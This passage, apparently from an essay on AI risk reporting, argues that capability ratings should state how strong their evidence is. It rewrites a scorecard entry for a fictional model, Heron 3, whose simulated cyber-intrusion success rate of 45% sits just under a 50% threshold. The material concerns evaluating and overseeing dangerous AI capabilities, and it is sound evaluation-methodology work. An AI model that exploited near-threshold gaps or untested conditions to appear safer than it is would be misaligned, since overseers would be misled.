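| 60% | 44 | 1 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 47.5 | −2.5 |

An evaluator who is right 80% of the time is still well worth listening to. If the evaluator is right less than about 57% of the time, the manager would do better to ignore the number and go by the rating. The objection to numbers is therefore correct when the evidence is very weak and the manager doesn't know it, since a manager who knew the evaluator was only guessing would ignore the report and lose nothing.

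A rating should come with a statement of how good the evidence is, whether the rating is a number or a word. A reader can't tell from "medium" alone whether the assessor had good evidence or guessed. An assessor with weak evidence can give a wide range, round it to the nearest power of ten, and say that it comes from judgment. It also helps to report what happens when the inputs change. If doubling the number of attackers would change the decision, the reader should know how the assessor estimated the number of attackers.

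According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies express risk as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another suitable form. Its examples run from a single word, such as "moderate", to a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros. The researchers found no specific guidance on how to show uncertainty in a usable form. The code also calls for "state of the art" risk modeling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term.

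### One scorecard line, rewritten

Talbot adds detail by putting more on the grid. In one example chart, the size of each symbol shows confidence, its shape shows how quickly the risk could change, and arrows show past and expected ratings. The chart includes about 15 kinds of information. Specialists who see the same chart every month could learn to read it, but most other people would find a few plain sentences easier.

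Imagine that the developer of a fictional AI model, Heron 3, publishes a scorecard with the line "Cybersecurity: below High". With the missing information restored, the entry might read as follows:

| | Heron 3, cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Rating | Below High, so we will add no further safeguards against hacking |
| Risk we assessed | Criminals with little skill use the model to break into small companies' networks and steal money |
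| Measured result | 54 of 120 simulated break-ins succeeded, or 45% (95% interval: 36–54%) |
| Distance from the threshold | The threshold is 50%, so the model was 6 break-ins short |
| What we did not test | Repeated attempts, several copies of the model working together, networks with alert defenders |
| Strength of the evidence | Limited: one test, which we designed and ran ourselves |
| Dissent | Two of our five reviewers would have rated the model High, because real attackers can try again |
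| What would change the rating | 60 or more successes when we repeat the test with five attempts per network, or a confirmed case of such a crime |

The original line was accurate, but it hid how close the decision was. The interval includes the threshold, so if the developer had used 120 different networks of the same kind, the model might well have passed 50%. (The interval covers only the luck of which networks were in the test, and does not allow for differences between simulated networks and real ones.)

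The dissenting reviewers also have a good argument. The model failed on 66 networks. If a second attempt succeeded on just one in ten of those, the total would rise to about 61, above the threshold. But the test also left out alert defenders, who would probably stop some of the attacks that succeeded and so lower the total.

Dissent and strength of evidence need separate rows because people can agree with a rating and still consider the evidence for it weak, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic's reports. The last row matters most to anyone who will rely on the rating for a long time. A small company can see from that row that the rating could change after the next test, so it shouldn't base a three-year security plan on the rating.

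When the result is this close, the developer might do better to add the safeguards anyway if they are cheap. Few people who saw only "below High" would think to suggest that. A one-sentence summary could read: "The rating is below High, but the score of 45% was close to the 50% threshold, and two of five reviewers disagreed."
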